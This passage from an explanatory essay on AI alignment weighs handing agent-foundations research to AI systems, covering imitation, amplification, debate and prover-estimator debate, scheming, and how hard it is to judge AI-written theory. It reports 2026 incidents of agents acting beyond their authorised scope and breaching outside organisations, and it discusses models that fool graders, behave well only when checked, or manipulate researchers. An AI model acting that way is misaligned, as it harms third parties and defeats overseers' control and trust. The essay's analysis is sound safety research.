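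Carlsmith also describes a more general view he has encountered, which he calls "if science then scheming". On this view, any AI system that does serious science as well as the best people will scheme by default, because it will have started to reflect on itself and ask what it really wants, and will find that its answer differs from what people want. He doesn't examine the arguments for this in depth, but he notes that they imply strong predictions about how much science people could get from systems that don't scheme.

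### Copies of good people

Imitation might resolve the dilemma by making a system safe without making it weak. Yudkowsky finds this the most interesting idea in Christiano's scheme. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he grants that an exact copy of a person would be as safe as that person, and he names Christiano as someone he considers reasonably aligned. Ordinary training offers no such assurance, because a system that learns to win a person's approval may share none of that person's aims.

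His objection is that copying somebody exactly takes more ability than the person has. His example is Shusaku, a famous Japanese Go player of the 19th century. A program can beat Shusaku just by finding better moves, but to play so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, it has to find the moves he would have made. Similarly, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

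An AI that could learn to copy a researcher in every respect would have to be able to represent something like a whole human brain. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would already be a superintelligence. Developers would have to build this AI before they had the safe copies they wanted for alignment research, so they would face the dilemma one step earlier. In 2022 he added that people's words show only the surface of their thinking. A system that learned from words alone could reproduce the thinking only if it was powerful enough to work out what was going on inside the people who wrote them.

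Yudkowsky says that whether a rough copy of Christiano would be good enough depends entirely on how it is rough. If it behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, and the developers knew this for certain, he would be fairly comfortable with it. If they knew only that its output was numerically close to Christiano's, he would expect a clever system to exploit the small differences. If they knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a person, they would have no protection against anything that people can't detect.

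Yudkowsky also discusses a method Christiano had once suggested for getting faithful copies out of untrusted systems. Developers would train a million varied systems to predict what a person would do, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict well. Whenever the predictions differed enough, the developers would ask a real person and discard the systems that had been wrong. Yudkowsky estimated that it might take 14 million checks to be sure of catching one kind of dishonest predictor. Each check takes a day of someone's thinking, so the total would be about 38,000 years of work. Running a million systems instead of one would also be prohibitively expensive.

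Christiano thought the number of checks could be far smaller, but by then he had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons. He agreed that slowness was a problem, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach.

Christiano agrees that exact imitation is implausible, and his main answer is that he hopes to rely instead on informed oversight and reliability. In informed oversight, a smarter system, made up of an amplified group of copies of the previous one, inspects a weaker system. It has good access to the weaker system's internal workings and reports whether an action has a harmful purpose. Reliability means finding in advance the situations where a system would behave worst, or understanding the system well enough to rule them out. If both work, a poor copy will make plenty of mistakes but won't search for ways to do harm, so being less intelligent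 needn't make it less safe. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either turned out to be impossible.

Christiano's answer needs overseers that stay ahead of the systems they inspect, round after round, so it gives up what made imitation attractive, that people could trust the copy without understanding it. Hubinger points out that a trained system might become stronger than the group it learned to imitate, because it has to find a more compact way of doing what the group does. Even a stronger overseer might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Christiano's answer avoids the problem of exact copying, but people would have to know that inspection works before they could rely on it.

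Approval has a different weakness. Hubinger observes that a system trained to win approval may come up with ideas that no person would have had, which new theory needs. It may also produce ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be empty. People will see the problem if the bad ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, training by approval will look better than it is until then. A definition of trust could easily take years to fail, as the earlier attempts at MIRI did. Hubinger mentions that people could make approval behave more like imitation by scoring each answer by how close it is to what they would have done before they saw it. That protects them from a convincing bad answer, but it also removes the reward for a good answer that they would never have thought of.

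### The dilemma in 2026

Today's strongest models don't fit the imitation proposal well, because developers first train them to predict human text, then train them further on whether their answers succeed, which rewards results more than resemblance to a person. They aren't narrow provers either. All five models in Adamczewski and Bloom's test on Erdős problems were general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the test doesn't show how a specialised prover would have done.

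But the test treated general models somewhat like provers, by cutting them off from the internet and accepting only checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra still solved a few problems. So developers can get some of the safety of a narrow prover by restricting what a general model can reach and what they accept from it. Because this protection comes from the set-up, it disappears when somebody runs the same model with wider access.

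Events in 2026 show why that matters. OpenAI reported that its agents had acted outside their permitted scope, and in one case, during a July test of hacking skills, they attacked a company unconnected to the test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. OpenAI had also planned to follow the model that did best on the Erdős problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved that release and that Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

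These incidents support the claim that systems good enough to help with theory can also do serious harm, and they show that developers can fail to keep a system within the limits they thought they had set. They are weaker evidence of scheming, because an agent that ignores its limits to get a task done is dangerous but needn't have a hidden long-term goal. More careful restrictions might also stop such an agent. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside the companies can say how many problems they have missed.

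Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests. The two companies were judging different models, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision. The rating is weak evidence against the view that any system doing serious science will scheme. If research-level mathematics were enough to trigger scheming, the strongest models would probably show signs of it by now. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and a system that was good at scheming would also do well in safety tests.

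No system has reached the level Rogero is talking about. The models of 2026 haven't shown that they can find the definitions that agent foundations lacks, so the year's evidence can't show whether people could contain a system that can. Containment would probably also hinder the search for definitions more than it hinders proving theorems. A model can prove a theorem about successors in a sealed environment with a library of mathematics. To work out what trust between an agent and its successor ought to mean, it may have to read much of what people have written about trust, deception and control, and it would then know most of what STEM AI was meant to leave out.

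## Whether people can tell good theory from bad

Suppose a model working under good safeguards produces a new definition of trust between an agent and its successor, along with a theorem about it. Someone then has to decide whether the definition is good. The delegation argument depends on people getting such decisions right. Its supporters mostly expect people to do so, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

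For some problems, checking an answer is obviously easier than finding one. Nobody has found the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a puzzle, but a laptop could multiply a proposed pair of factors in well under a second. For other problems the advantage shrinks or disappears. For example, it is very hard to check that a program has no subtle bugs, even though a programmer can easily introduce one.

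Carlsmith thinks how well people can judge research depends mostly on what they can check it against. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Physicists and biologists also have to answer fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was a good one, but new experiments tend to bring them into agreement. Mathematicians have a good record of telling which proofs are right. Conceptual research can't rely on either experiments or proofs. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test it with mathematics and observation.

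People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual work. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree reasonably well about which papers are good, but much less about who is right. Alignment researchers don't even agree about which existing alignment research is good, so they would also disagree about whether a system matches the best experts.

He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could read it and try to follow the physics, or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Usually people do some of both. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, and because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it, so the story would be very weak evidence.

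So a definition from a model can be harder to judge than the same definition from a colleague. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, but they may not have it for a model, which could have learned to write whatever its graders like. One remedy is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If people can judge answers at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some idea of how far to trust it on level 3. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't work on a scheming model, which could behave well only on the problems that people can check.

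### A true theorem about the wrong thing

The problem of trust in successors shows how much a formal check leaves to human judgement. Recall that the parent program needs a proof in its formal system T before it departs from its default action. Suppose a model proposes this definition:

*The parent trusts a successor if, for every action the successor takes, T proves that the action is at least as good as the default.*

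The model then proves in two lines that the parent trusts every successor that uses T and follows the parent's own rule. Such a successor takes either the default or an action that it has already proved in T to be at least as good as the default. A proof assistant such as Lean would accept this proof, and the parent could prove the result too. Löb's theorem therefore no longer seems to be an obstacle.

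In fact the definition is useless. Write Does(a) for "the successor takes action a", Good(a) for "a is at least as good as the default", and □ for "T proves". Under the definition, trust means that

for every a, Does(a) → □Good(a).

But before the parent can build the successor, it needs

□(for every a, Does(a) → Good(a)).

The two statements differ only in where the box goes. To get from one to the other, the parent would have to assume □Good(a) → Good(a), which says that if T proves an action is good, then it is good. Löb's theorem rules that assumption out. So the parent can prove that it "trusts" the successor and still be unable to build the successor.

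The definition also counts some terrible successors as trusted. If T contains a contradiction, it proves every sentence, including "setting fire to the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing", so a successor that then sets the fire still meets the definition.

The proof contains no mistake, so checking it would not reveal the flaw. A reader who knows Löb's theorem would probably spot the misplaced box quickly, because they know what the definition was meant to achieve. A reader who doesn't know the theorem might think the problem was solved.

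Theorists could add tests, such as requiring that the parent never trusts a successor that would burn down the laboratory. But a definition under which the parent trusts only successors that always take the default would pass this test, even though those successors are pointless. Theorists have to think of enough tests to exclude the bad definitions without yet knowing what the good one looks like.

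Mistakes of this kind are common even when everybody knows what the theorem should be. Someone informally tested Aristotle, an AI system that turns ordinary mathematics into formal proofs, and judged that only about two-thirds of its formal statements meant what they were supposed to mean. One task was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed on either pan of a balance, can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the claim that there is only one. A reader can catch this by comparing the formal statement with the original problem, but to check a definition of trust, the reader has to compare it with a worry that nobody has managed to write down properly.

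### The client and the expert

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people who hand this work to AI systems will usually be like the reader who doesn't know Löb's theorem. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

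A better expert wouldn't solve this, because the client doesn't know what they need or which requests make sense. The client may misunderstand a good expert, or hire a bad one, because it takes some expertise to tell an expert from someone who is merely confident. Worst of all, the client may never find out that anything went wrong, in which case they can't learn by trial and error.

In an example from Wentworth, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and it says yes. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it was only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, even though it has nothing to do with the plan. Wentworth thinks a fair number of people would catch this mistake but expects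 real ones to be subtler.

The same ignorance affects training, because developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, and people who can't tell expert alignment research from a convincing imitation will reward both. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out". It accepts that people only have to grade the research, not produce it, but warns that this advantage may be small. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed publicly about how suddenly AI would take off, and many people who followed the debate couldn't tell who was right. AI systems might produce a lot of research like that, full of reasonable points that nobody knows how to weigh.

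One commenter thought Wentworth's argument proved too much, because people successfully pay others for mental work they couldn't do themselves, and most office jobs consist of such work. A later reviewer of the post defended the idea that understanding a solution is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argued, someone who had really solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone who hadn't, which would be very strange and doesn't seem to be the case.

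Another reader concluded that if people can't recognise good alignment research, they can't do it themselves either. Wentworth answered that people's expertise isn't fixed. As they understand alignment better, they can judge more of the work and so hand more of it over. Even partial knowledge helps, and he advises anyone who hopes to delegate the problem to study its hard parts first.

His objection therefore limits delegation more than it rules it out. It applies strongly to a company that plans to ask its models for a theory of trust but employs nobody who knows the subject, and less to experienced theorists, who would at least know about Löb's theorem. But the comparison with office work is less reassuring than it looks, because a client who can't do accounts still learns of a mistake when the tax office sends a penalty, while someone who relies on a bad theory of trust may learn of the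 mistake only when a successor does something terrible.

Even if some theorists can recognise a good definition, they may not be able to persuade anyone else. According to one commenter on Carlsmith's essay, a few scientists with good judgement see the answer early, from hints and indirect evidence, then collect more direct evidence until the others have to accept it. Philosophers can't settle arguments this way, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves. If a company asks its own experts to judge AI-written theory, some of them could recognise the right answer and the company could still act on the wrong one.

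### What a check leaves out

Carlsmith hopes to begin with experimental research, partly because people are better at judging it. Another commenter doubted that experiments protect people from conceptual mistakes as well as this suggests. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, and found two answers, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would give the same two numbers. He thinks the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, and that the researchers tacitly assumed it was being reabsorbed. He suspects that some of Carlsmith's examples of experimental alignment research also measure something other than what their authors think.

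Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, people can probably test it. He classifies research by how people can check it, not by how much conceptual thinking goes into it. His reply seems fair, but somebody still has to suggest the explanation. The commenter then raised a harder problem. If you ask a model whether a paper lacks some key idea and it names one, you can usually check whether the idea matters, but if its answer is that the paper looks fine, you can't check that nothing is missing.

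Carlsmith thinks this problem is much the same in other fields. Companies that ask a model for a better neural network design can't see the designs it failed to suggest either, so they have a commercial reason to learn to draw out a model's best ideas. Another commenter proposed a lower standard, requiring only that a model mention every important consideration it knows about, or that it miss no more than a human researcher would.

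These replies work better for mistakes that cost money. AI companies eventually learn from their revenue whether their models are good, and they can usually recover from a failure. Alignment has no equivalent of revenue. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work. Carlsmith broadly agreed that this is possible, and thinks it makes restraint in AI development more important.

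A check can also pass something that contains more than people asked for. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose people ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run it and count the moves, but that won't reveal whether it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Verifying that the program solves the cube is much easier than verifying that it wasn't optimised to do anything else.

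This gives careless developers an advantage. They can train a model directly on the test for X, whereas careful developers have no simple test for "X and nothing else". Yudkowsky thinks it very plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a safe project. Christiano agrees the problem is real, and his answer relies on overseers that can inspect how a model produces its outputs.

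A model has more room to slip in something that serves its own goals when it proposes a definition than when it gives a formal proof of a fixed statement, because people can accept the proof and ignore everything else about it. For example, a model with the goal of getting future AI systems to accept a particular kind of successor could propose a definition of trust that passes every test the theorists have written but also admits that kind. If another model searches for dangerous agents that satisfy the definition and finds none, the theorists still won't know whether it missed any, unless they can state the danger precisely enough for someone to prove that no such agent exists.

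### Setting AI systems against each other

People can use AI systems to help them judge work that is too long or too difficult for them to judge alone. Researchers call this scalable oversight. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won.

Suppose one model has written a large program and a second model looks for faults in it. The second model claims that a certain function gives a wrong result. The first steps through the function, and the second objects to one step, which uses a library of existing code. They now disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and a person can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the program.

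In theory, if the debaters had unlimited computing power, a person who could check only single steps could judge arguments far too long for anyone to read. Carlsmith is more doubtful about real cases. He doesn't think a giant team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating the details for them. But alignment researchers would start out knowing more than those workers, and at first they only have to judge work at the level of the best human experts.

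In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people acted as debaters and judges and argued about physics problems. Some dishonest debaters were evasive, or made ambiguous statements and decided later what they had meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to deal with these tricks, but they could not fix another problem. A dishonest debater can often make a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can find.

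They illustrate this with RSA-2048. The honest debater says the number has prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, since anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater says the proof behind the honest argument must also contain a mistake somewhere.

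Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. With the physics problems, they couldn't find a difference that a judge could use to tell the arguments apart. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding the error, and otherwise can't distinguish the argument from a good one.

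Such arguments aren't hard to make. The debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and then repeats the process. After enough rounds, the argument probably rests on several false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones are false, so they can't reveal the flaw under questioning.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it would take many flaws to invalidate it. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument, and that this problem may limit capability amplification as well as debate. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reason is that an AI system's own chain of reasoning may be short while the version a person could follow is too long for the system to write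 out.

Experts have a similar difficulty, because part of their confidence comes from experience. They can be right to be 90% sure of something and still be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The theorists at MIRI's workshop were in roughly this position when their formal solutions still bothered them. If they had been judging a debate and a model had asked which step they objected to, they would have had no answer.

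### A debate where nobody has to find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to deal with hidden flaws. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. At the end, a person judges something small enough to check directly. The prover scores by exposing errors in the estimates, but only if it names the right direction.

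Suppose a dishonest prover splits its argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely choose a true claim, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover does the same with that claim, the next estimate will be off by at most about one point. So the prover gains very little from hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

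Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover is guaranteed a minimum average score against any estimator, if the prover can answer every smaller claim and its argument is stable. They also prove that for any prover, even a dishonest one, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average score. The limit is not much more than the honest minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Developers can therefore use the prover's score to check whether training has worked.

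An argument is stable if small doubts about its smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong. In the paper's example, two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn it, you would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If you choose that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being discredited, but the conclusion is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4.

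The guarantee is weaker for mathematical arguments. If a proof needs all ten of its lemmas to be right, ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. When d is 5, that score is about 1/4,000 for an argument as stable as the drug argument and 1/1,000,000 for the proof. Scores that small would be hard to tell from noise in training. The computation that the theorem allows the estimator also grows more than eightfold with each extra claim per step.

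If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the prover loses and people reject the conclusion. This is the safe way to fail, but it might happen often with theory that depends on long exact chains of reasoning. In the 2025 version, one way to make an argument stable was to gather several independent pieces of evidence for each claim. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* argues that this doesn't work if the evidence is secretly related, though its author says that no specialist has checked the argument. Shared errors cause the same problem when copies of a model vote.

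Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first definition of stability was wrong. It used conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each claim, so the main theorem in an early preprint contained an error. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it. They were fortunate that the bad definition led to a mistake in the proof, since mathematicians are good at finding those. Checking the proof would not reveal the misplaced box, because every step of that proof is correct.

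The method also requires a question with a yes-or-no answer that somebody could in principle prove from many small judgements that people get right. The question of whether a definition of trust passes the notebook test may meet these conditions, but nobody knows how to prove in this way that a definition is the right one.

Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, said she was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether hidden flaws are a problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou then ran what they call the first complete test of the method, using language models. They chose reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully set the rewards to match the theory, but still ran into trouble with the incentives.

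Tasks with checkable answers are also the easy case. For conceptual work, Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets them do better. Theorists could do this with the definition of trust that has a misplaced box. They could show it to mathematicians who don't know Löb's theorem, let some of them watch two models debate it, and count how many in each group notice the problem. This experiment would be cheap and would test debate on the kind of mistake that matters most in agent foundations, though experimenters can plant only mistakes they already understand.

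### When no agreed standard exists

A definition might also be neither right nor wrong. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, discusses this possibility in a later essay on "human-like philosophy". Philosophers often try to work out how a concept applies to cases people don't normally consider. As Carlsmith points out, AI systems will have to do this often, because they will meet situations unlike any in their training.

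His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their moral views to this case in several ways, and there may be no fact that makes one of them correct. They may still care a great deal which way an AI system chooses, and want it to reason as they would, even if they can't describe how they reason. Teaching a system to reason as they do would be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a particular culture. Different people would also want different things from it, just as they disagree about whose values an AI should serve.

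Carlsmith thinks people don't have to settle ethics or decision theory before they build advanced AI. They have to take the next few steps well, without knowing everything that comes after. Many borderline cases matter less because they are borderline. Nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself to outside computers.

Manipulation worries him more. A superintelligent system could influence people in ways that they can't understand, so it would have to work out for itself which of these count as manipulation, and in a way that people would endorse. He expects advanced systems to be able to do this eventually, but making sure that they are inclined to is harder. The problem is also urgent, because most of the advanced systems that help with alignment research will probably be able to manipulate the researchers.

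Some of agent foundations doesn't depend on human attitudes. The misplaced box, for example, is a mistake whatever anyone values. But the parent program also compares actions by how good they are, and a successor that learns more about the world may have to decide what "good" means in cases the parent never considered. If the successor extends the idea differently than the parent would, whether the parent should still trust it may depend partly on what people would accept after thinking about it.

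For that part of the theory, people can compare a model's proposal only with their own considered reactions. A manipulative model could influence those reactions directly. Debate wouldn't remove this danger, because a person also judges the debate in the end.

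## How the AI route compares with working on agent foundations directly

People could also keep trying to finish the theory themselves. How much they would gain by doing this alongside the AI route depends partly on how much the two routes have in common. Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, argued about this with Christiano in 2017 in the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). In that post, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why he doubted that agent foundations would help much and why he preferred approaches like Christiano's.

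### Whether solving one would solve the other

Christiano claimed that capability amplification is easier in a simple formal sense. Anyone who solved agent foundations would also have solved capability amplification, but not the other way round. Mathematicians call this sort of argument a reduction. His goes roughly like this:

1. A solution to agent foundations would break good thinking into steps explicit enough to build out of transistors, the switches in a computer chip. One step might be a single logical deduction, or a small change to the probability of a hypothesis.
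2. Capability amplification only has to break thinking into steps that a person can carry out.
3. A person can carry out any step that transistors can.
4. So a breakdown that solves the first problem also solves the second.

The converse fails because people can also do things that nobody knows how to write down, such as noticing that a proof looks suspicious.

If a program needs 10¹⁵ steps and a person takes a second over each, the work takes about 32 million years. Christiano added the condition that the steps must be efficient enough for people to carry out while the system is in training, so either the theory has to yield fairly large steps or people have to pass the small ones to a computer. He also thought that working out every response in advance, as theorists must in agent foundations, is harder but gives them better grounds to believe that the breakdown works and stays aligned.

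Dai didn't see how the reduction could work. If you had a complete, safe AI, people in an amplification scheme could copy what it does step by step. But suppose you only had a way for an agent with precisely defined values to keep those values while it rewrites itself. Dai asked how that would help a group of short-lived people, who don't know their own values, divide up an arbitrary task.

When Christiano restated the argument in terms of steps, Dai replied that the solution might, for example, be to search all possible actions and choose the one that scores best by your utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much you want it. Dai said "that doesn't help me because I don't have a utility function". Christiano had offered to go into more detail, but the discussion moved on to whether safe systems could keep up with unsafe ones, and this point stayed unsettled.

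Much of the dispute is about what counts as a solution. Christiano seems to have had in mind a complete recipe for good thinking that a group of people could follow, while Dai was thinking of answers to the field's open problems. A perfect answer to the problem of trust in successors would specify when a parent program should approve a successor, but not how to split a month of research into day-long pieces. So Dai is right if a solution means an answer to an open problem, but his example doesn't cover the whole field. With a theory of logical uncertainty, people could work out how likely a conjecture is on the evidence so far without a utility function. The reduction is therefore more plausible for the parts of the theory about what to believe than for the parts about what to do.

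Even a perfect reduction wouldn't show that people will find capability amplification easier, because a stronger result is sometimes easier to reach. For example, suppose you want to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Knowing only that the sum so far is a square doesn't tell you whether adding the next odd number gives another. It's easier to prove the stronger claim that the sum is n², because adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Researchers at MIRI could hope that agent foundations is also easier despite being the stronger result. The reduction also covers only the amplification part of Christiano's scheme, not the training of a new system after each round.

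### The same difficulties on both routes

Christiano argued more broadly that the problems he had met in his own scheme would turn up in agent foundations too. For example, some of the hypotheses in Solomonoff's ideal predictor could predict well for a long time and then fail disastrously, much as a trained network might in an unfamiliar situation. Theorists would have to find a way to inspect those hypotheses or work out which features make them fail, and either method would probably help with neural networks as well. Dai thought instead that a predictor with this flaw is probably the wrong ideal, and that theorists should look for a better one rather than patch it.

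By 2018 Christiano had put his view more strongly. In the replies printed in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he said that most of the core difficulties of his approach would also affect research based on agent foundations. One is understanding which kinds of search produce systems with harmful goals of their own. Another is Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem, that a system meant to do only X may also have hidden aims. He doubted that progress on decision theory, logical uncertainty or trust in successors would make these problems qualitatively easier, and thought that working on those topics looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties".

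Christiano expected agent foundations to help a little, and possibly more if developers planned to do without large-scale machine learning altogether, which he considered a very serious handicap. One commenter replied that the choice was less stark, because Soares expected any aligned system to combine ordinary machine learning with quite different methods. Today's leading systems are still neural networks, which favours Christiano on this point.

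But if both routes lead to the same difficulties, this is no reason to think his route avoids them. He argued for it on the grounds that people make more progress on philosophical questions when they have a concrete plan to apply them to. The successor problem gives some support for that claim and some reason to doubt it. A concrete plan makes it obvious that the successor will be a network whose goals nobody can read off from its code, which a theorist who works only with formal systems might never have to face. However, a team with a concrete plan can also keep fixing the failures it sees without ever asking what it means by trust.

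### A funder's odds

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for agent foundations, but found the results less persuasive than the basic case about not understanding what one is building. Dewey agreed with much of that basic case but doubted that this research would provide the missing understanding.

He assumed that the research was highly mature and that people had done relatively little other work on alignment. He then gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI around the time anyone could build advanced AI. His estimate fell to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account. So he expected other research to make up for the theory's absence in roughly half of the cases where the theory would have made the difference by itself.

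Both figures are conditional on the theory maturing. If the chance of that happening in time were only one in five, the 10% would become 2%. Dewey did not make this adjustment, and he expected some of his analysis to be wrong, so the figures are best read as a well-informed sceptic's rough view of the field.

Two things kept his estimate low. First, he had found no case in which somebody used a complete formal description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that their work was inspired by AIXI, an idealised agent based on Solomonoff's predictor, but he thought inspiration was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI was promising.

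The other was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey gave even more weight to the views of the foundation's technical advisers. Dai pointed out that all four advisers on its MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another commenter replied that one of the four, Christiano, had started out on MIRI's approach, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better.

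Dewey himself gave a reason not to rely too much on popularity. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. He thought this explanation was less likely to apply to AI researchers, because they had taken an interest in other topics MIRI proposed.

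Dewey's alternative was what he called learning to reason from humans, a family of approaches that includes Christiano's. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could also check with people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey thought this would fit well with ordinary AI research, and he expected some of the dangers he had overlooked to show up early, in systems too weak to do much damage.

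Dai thought it was too early to say that Christiano's approach was better than MIRI's. MIRI's had received at least ten times as much published discussion, so Christiano's might look more promising only because fewer people had looked for problems in it. Christiano accepted the basic point but replied that his proposals were easier to criticise because he was already writing code. Dai called this fair and said he didn't know how to weigh the two considerations.

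Later criticism has mostly supported Dai. Yudkowsky published his critique of capability amplification the next year, and by 2020 Barnes and Christiano had run into the problem of hidden flaws in debate. Developers now train the leading models partly on whether their answers succeed, so a model may reach a good answer by steps that nobody would endorse. That weakens the feature Dewey liked most. All this suggests that Dewey was too confident that other research would cover half the cases, though it doesn't make agent foundations more likely to apply to real systems.

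Even at 10%, Dewey was keen to support some of the work. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so a grant would make more difference. MIRI could also expand its work with more money, whereas most other technical safety work also needed a lot of the foundation's staff time. But the research did little to draw AI researchers into safety, and he expected most of the value of his grants to come from doing that. He wanted enough people in the field to keep testing whether the theory applies to advanced AI, and to find out if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's size in 2017 seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. One reader thought that as many people as are available should work on the subject, even if it had only a 10% chance of being decisive.

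### What the theory would have to apply to

People who defend agent foundations don't all expect the same thing from it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, collected the arguments in circulation and found four different cases:

- The research teaches people something useful about safety, such as how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. They call this incidental utility.
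- People are too confused about agency to align advanced AI, and becoming less confused would help even if they never found an exact theory. This is the case for "deconfusion".
- An exact theory would let people build at least one aligned system from the ground up (precise specification).
- An even more powerful theory would let people predict roughly what any agent will do, including one whose workings nobody understands (prediction).

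Precise specification requires only that people can understand and predict at least one AI system well enough, while prediction requires this for every AI system. A theory that covers only one specially designed system is useless unless somebody builds that system and persuades companies to use it in place of their neural networks. A theory that covers every system would apply to those networks directly, but is much harder to find. Rice and Manheim know of no MIRI researcher who has argued for prediction, but Wentworth does, and thinks it is enough to make agent foundations the top priority.

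The alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts that either kind of theory exists. He expects MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support several further layers of reasoning. Economists have tried to build such layers, from the preferences of individual buyers to markets to inflation and recessions, but each layer adds new assumptions. If each of three layers has an 80% chance of holding, all three hold only about half the time.

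It isn't settled how to draw the line between precise and imprecise theories. Rice made the distinction in an earlier forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), and Manheim commented there that he disagreed with a key part of it. Their joint paper keeps the distinction but treats a plan's assumptions separately from a theory's layers.

A theory might be useful without describing a whole AI system. One commenter under Dewey's post compared it with temporal logic, which programmers use when several processes share the same data. These processes can corrupt the data by changing it at the same time, or they can all wait for one another forever. Temporal logic lets a programmer state precisely that every process that asks for the data will eventually get it, and check a design against this requirement before writing the program. The programmer still has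 to make the program fast and design its user interface. A condition for trusting successors could similarly serve as a check on one part of a design.

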